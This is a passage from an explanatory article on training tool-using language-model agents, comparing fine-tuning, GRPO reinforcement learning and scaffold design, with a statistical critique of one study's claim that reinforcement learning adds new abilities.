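After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 ran without demonstrations in its context, and the shorter context cut its time per question from 9.0 seconds to 2.7. Fine-tuning also made the agent less sensitive to a faulty tool. When the search tool returned "None" half the time, the prompted version of GPT-3.5 lost 10.6 points and the fine-tuned version lost 5.6. When the tool returned unrelated results instead, the losses were 8.8 and 2.0 points. A few demonstrations can't cover many bad searches, but Chen and colleagues suggest that the training data included some from which GPT-4 had recovered.

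Fine-tuning, like prompting, depends on the starting model. GPT-3.5 scored about 35% after training on 100 trajectories, while the Llama models couldn't learn the ReAct format from 200. The benefits of training also hardly carried over to yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions from other datasets.

*AgentTuning* (2023) mixed trajectories from several kinds of agent task with general training data to get broader gains. It reports that the resulting models also did well on agent tasks they hadn't trained on, and suggests that the underlying model "inherently possesses the capability" for such tasks. If so, even fine-tuning works partly by drawing out abilities the model already has.

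### ToolLLaMA

Vicuna and Alpaca, the two LLaMA models that never completed an instruction with ReAct or tree search (DFSDT), are the clearest cases of a missing skill. Qin and colleagues created ToolLLaMA by fine-tuning another model from the same family, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, on the 126,486 successful solutions that ChatGPT had found using DFSDT. ToolLLaMA passed 29.0% of the test instructions with ReAct and 66.7% with DFSDT.

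With the DFSDT search, ToolLLaMA did about as well as its teacher, ChatGPT, which had a pass rate of 64.8%. The search raised ToolLLaMA's pass rate by 37.7 points, the largest gain of any model in the test, and without it ToolLLaMA was well behind ChatGPT. But a small LLaMA model would probably have been unable to operate the search without the training.

ToolLLaMA learned to use tools from their documentation rather than just memorizing the ones in its training data. Prompts that contain tool descriptions rely on the same skill. On instructions that needed a single tool, its pass rate with DFSDT was 57% for tools from the training data, 61% for new tools in familiar categories, and 62% for tools in new categories. ChatGPT both supplied the training data and graded these results, so the grading may have favored solutions that resembled its own.

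### Reinforcement learning with tools

In fine-tuning of this kind, the model imitates trajectories that someone else has selected, whereas in reinforcement learning it makes its own attempts, and training makes the choices in the successful ones more likely.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, has the agent attempt the same problem several times. Each attempt i gets a reward r_i, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its advantage is

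A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage, and lowers it for those with a negative one.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless search in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the search that found the answer.

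If all eight of the attempts GRPO samples for a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. At a 1% success rate, this happens 92% of the time. The model therefore learns mainly from problems it can already solve occasionally, which is a reason to suspect that GRPO makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. But what the model learns on those problems might also help it with problems it had never solved.

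### The dispute over new abilities

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, can help test whether training adds abilities or only makes a model more reliable. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 10% to 60% per attempt. After 64 attempts, both the original and the trained model will almost certainly have solved it. The trained model's lead should therefore shrink as k grows if training only made it more reliable, but some of the lead should remain if training added abilities.

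Yue and colleagues (2025) applied this test to models trained on math problems with automatically checked answers. According to Zhai and colleagues' summary, the trained and untrained models' scores converged at large k. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had shifted probability among solutions the model could already produce.

Zhai and colleagues asked whether the same holds for agents that use tools. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200 HotpotQA questions. Half had two steps, like the one about the film's director, and half were comparisons. They trained one copy of the model to imitate a written solution to each question, and another with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the same questions.

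The researchers then gave each version 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions of each type, with up to five searches per attempt. They also included 100 math problems without a tool as a control. The table shows the average success rate on one attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, both in percent.

| Problems | Attempts | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
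|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | 1 | 36.3 | 27.4 | 33.5 |
| Two-step | 64 | 77 | 73 | 81 |
| Comparison | 1 | 18.6 | 39.8 | 27.8 |
| Comparison | 64 | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Math, no tool | 1 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| Math, no tool | 64 | 84 | 89 | 84 |

On the two-step questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the untrained one with a single attempt, but solved four more questions with 64 attempts. This is the opposite of the pattern on math problems. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems the model could solve, adding some that the untrained model couldn't solve "at any sampling budget".

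### Five questions gained and one lost

The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The trained model solved five two-step questions that the untrained one had missed, and missed one that the untrained one had solved. If the two versions were equally good, each of these six questions would be equally likely to go either way. A split of five to one or wider would then occur with probability

2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ = 0.22

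so chance alone would produce a result like this more than a fifth of the time.

The untrained model may still be able to solve a question that it missed 64 times. If its true success rate were 4.6%, all 64 attempts would fail 5% of the time. If the trained and untrained models both had a 2% success rate on a question, each would solve it within 64 attempts with probability 0.73, so exactly one of them would solve it about 40% of the time. Fifteen such questions would produce about six disagreements, the number Zhai and colleagues found.

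The math problems show how much these counts can vary. The imitation-trained model solved five that the untrained model had missed and lost none, although its training data contained no math. That net gain is larger than the four two-step questions credited to reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues treat the math results as showing no systematic effect, and the difference of four may not reflect one either.

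Zhai and colleagues simulated new sets of attempts to estimate 95% confidence intervals of 2 to 8 for questions gained and 1 to 5 for questions lost. They take these as evidence that the split isn't sampling noise, but the intervals overlap. Neither interval can include negative numbers, so both lying above zero doesn't show that the gains exceed the losses.

The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because the researchers trained only one model with each method. After 850 of its 1,000 training steps, the reinforcement-learning model solved 78 two-step questions, only one more than the untrained model. A variant with an extra reward for finding new combinations of pages also solved 78, though a hardware conflict had stopped its training early.

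Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to training that "reweights" strategies the model already had. On the five questions gained, the untrained model had found the page with the name it needed but had not used the name properly in its second search. After training, the model copied the name directly into its next query.

This could be a real improvement without strictly being a new ability, because a small rise in a low success rate can move a question from unsolved to solved within 64 attempts.

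### Reinforcement learning against imitation

The contrast between the two trained models is stronger. On the two-step questions, the reinforcement-learning model solved nine that the imitation model missed, while the imitation model solved one that the reinforcement-learning model missed. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. This result is less conclusive than it seems, because the study made several such comparisons and the same limits on training runs apply. It also doesn't show whether reinforcement learning improved on the untrained model.

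Imitation seems to have narrowed the model's behavior, and repeated attempts help less when they are nearly the same. In 64 attempts at a two-step question, the model trained by imitation tried an average of only 14.7 different sequences of searches, compared with 40.1 for the untrained model and 45.5 for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

Imitation did, however, produce the best single-attempt score on the comparison questions, where its training examples showed a simple routine of looking up one thing and then the other.

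Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference on two-step questions to the kind of training, since both models trained on the same 200 questions. But the amount and source of the data also differed. The imitation model trained on one solution per question, which the researchers built by filling in a template with HotpotQA's annotated evidence. The queries in these solutions were the exact titles of the right pages, which an agent may not have when it starts. The reinforcement-learning model trained on about 16,000 of its own attempts.

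Chen and colleagues, by contrast, used solutions that GPT-4 had found by searching, including some with failed searches. The result is therefore evidence against imitating tidy, scripted solutions more than against imitation in general. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts from reinforcement learning.

### When a prompt or setting does as well as training

Changing the scaffold can produce some of the same improvements as training. On the comparison questions, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score from 18.6% to 27.8%, but the untrained model reached 31.6% when limited to two searches instead of five. Under that limit, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 29.9%, so the training no longer improved the single-attempt score. The model trained by imitation still did better, at 41.0%.

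A developer would have to choose the limit using separate questions, since choosing it from the test results would overstate the gain. But the case shows why a trained model should be compared with a well-tuned untrained one. Otherwise, training can get credit for a gain that a better setting would have produced on its own.

Other comparisons favor prompting partly because the prompted model is larger. In the simulated web shop, PaLM reached 40.0% with a ReAct prompt, while an agent trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on 10,587 further requests reached 28.7%. The best fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 in *FireAct* scored 41.0% on HotpotQA, while GPT-4 scored 45.0% with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt and no search tool. Prompting the larger model may be the better choice for a developer who can afford it, but these results don't show how much prompting could help the smaller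 one.

In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and rebuilt ALFWorld with tool calls and three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold gives a one-line description of each tool. The middle one also lists the tools that will work at each step, and the richest adds full tool descriptions and a note of what the agent is carrying.

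Without any training, GPT-5 Mini completed 17.1% of the two-object tasks in the minimal scaffold and 61.0% in the richest. The two small Qwen2.5 models failed nearly all of these tasks in every scaffold before training. But the game's own software supplies the list of working tools, so part of the improvement comes from outside help that many real environments couldn't provide.

### Skills tied to one scaffold

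Training can also make a model dependent on the scaffold it trained in. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with one set of tool names and then changed them. The call `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`, and the prompt described the new format.

After GRPO training in the minimal scaffold, the model succeeded in 2.7% of games with the new tools, down from 13.5% before any training. So training had taught it to play the game with one set of tools but made it worse at using another.

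With a second training method, which also assigns credit to individual steps, the model failed because it called the new tools incorrectly. After training in the minimal scaffold, 81% of its calls were invalid, such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`, which fit neither the old format nor the new one. After training in the richest scaffold, 96% of its calls were valid, and its success rate fell much less, from 86.9% to 69.6%. Training with full tool descriptions had probably taught it to rely on the descriptions instead of memorizing the calls. Models trained in the minimal scaffold coped with a smaller change that only renamed the tools and their arguments, so the problem depends on the size of the change.

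Adding a better scaffold after training didn't make up for training without it. With GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.5 points higher when it trained in the richest scaffold than when it trained in the minimal one and switched to the richest for the test. For the 3-billion-parameter model, a short extra round of training in the new scaffold closed part of a similar gap. These results come from small models and mostly from one game, though a test in the simulated web shop showed a similar pattern.

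The gain from training also depends on the scaffold. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO through four existing coding scaffolds. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 22.6 points with Codex, 6.2 with Pi, 4.8 with Claude Code and 0.6 with Qwen Code. Qwen Code comes from the model's own developer, so the model may already have been used to it. In that case, much of the 22.6-point gain with Codex could come from learning to work with an unfamiliar scaffold rather than to fix software.

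One remedy is to vary the scaffold during training. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided a scaffold into five parts: the system prompt, the tool interface, the presentation of results, the handling of context and the workflow. Three versions of each part give 243 possible scaffolds. They trained on 18 of these, chosen so that every pair of versions from two different parts appeared equally often. The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B on a benchmark of office-style tasks.

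| Training | Original scaffold | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| One scaffold | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 scaffolds | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

Training in one scaffold also helped in the others, so the model had learned something general about the tasks. But the model scored nearly 12 points lower in the unseen combinations than in the scaffold it had trained in. Training across 18 scaffolds reduced this gap to one point and barely lowered the score in the original scaffold.

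The "unseen" combinations were made of parts that had appeared separately in training, so they were a fairly easy test. Claude Code was new as a whole, and training on 18 scaffolds gave an advantage of only 3.6 points there. On other benchmarks, training in a single scaffold sometimes made a model score slightly lower in Claude Code than it did without training. Qwen3-4B, for instance, fell from 6.8% to 5.8% on a set of professional tasks after GRPO in one scaffold, but reached 14.8% after training in 18.
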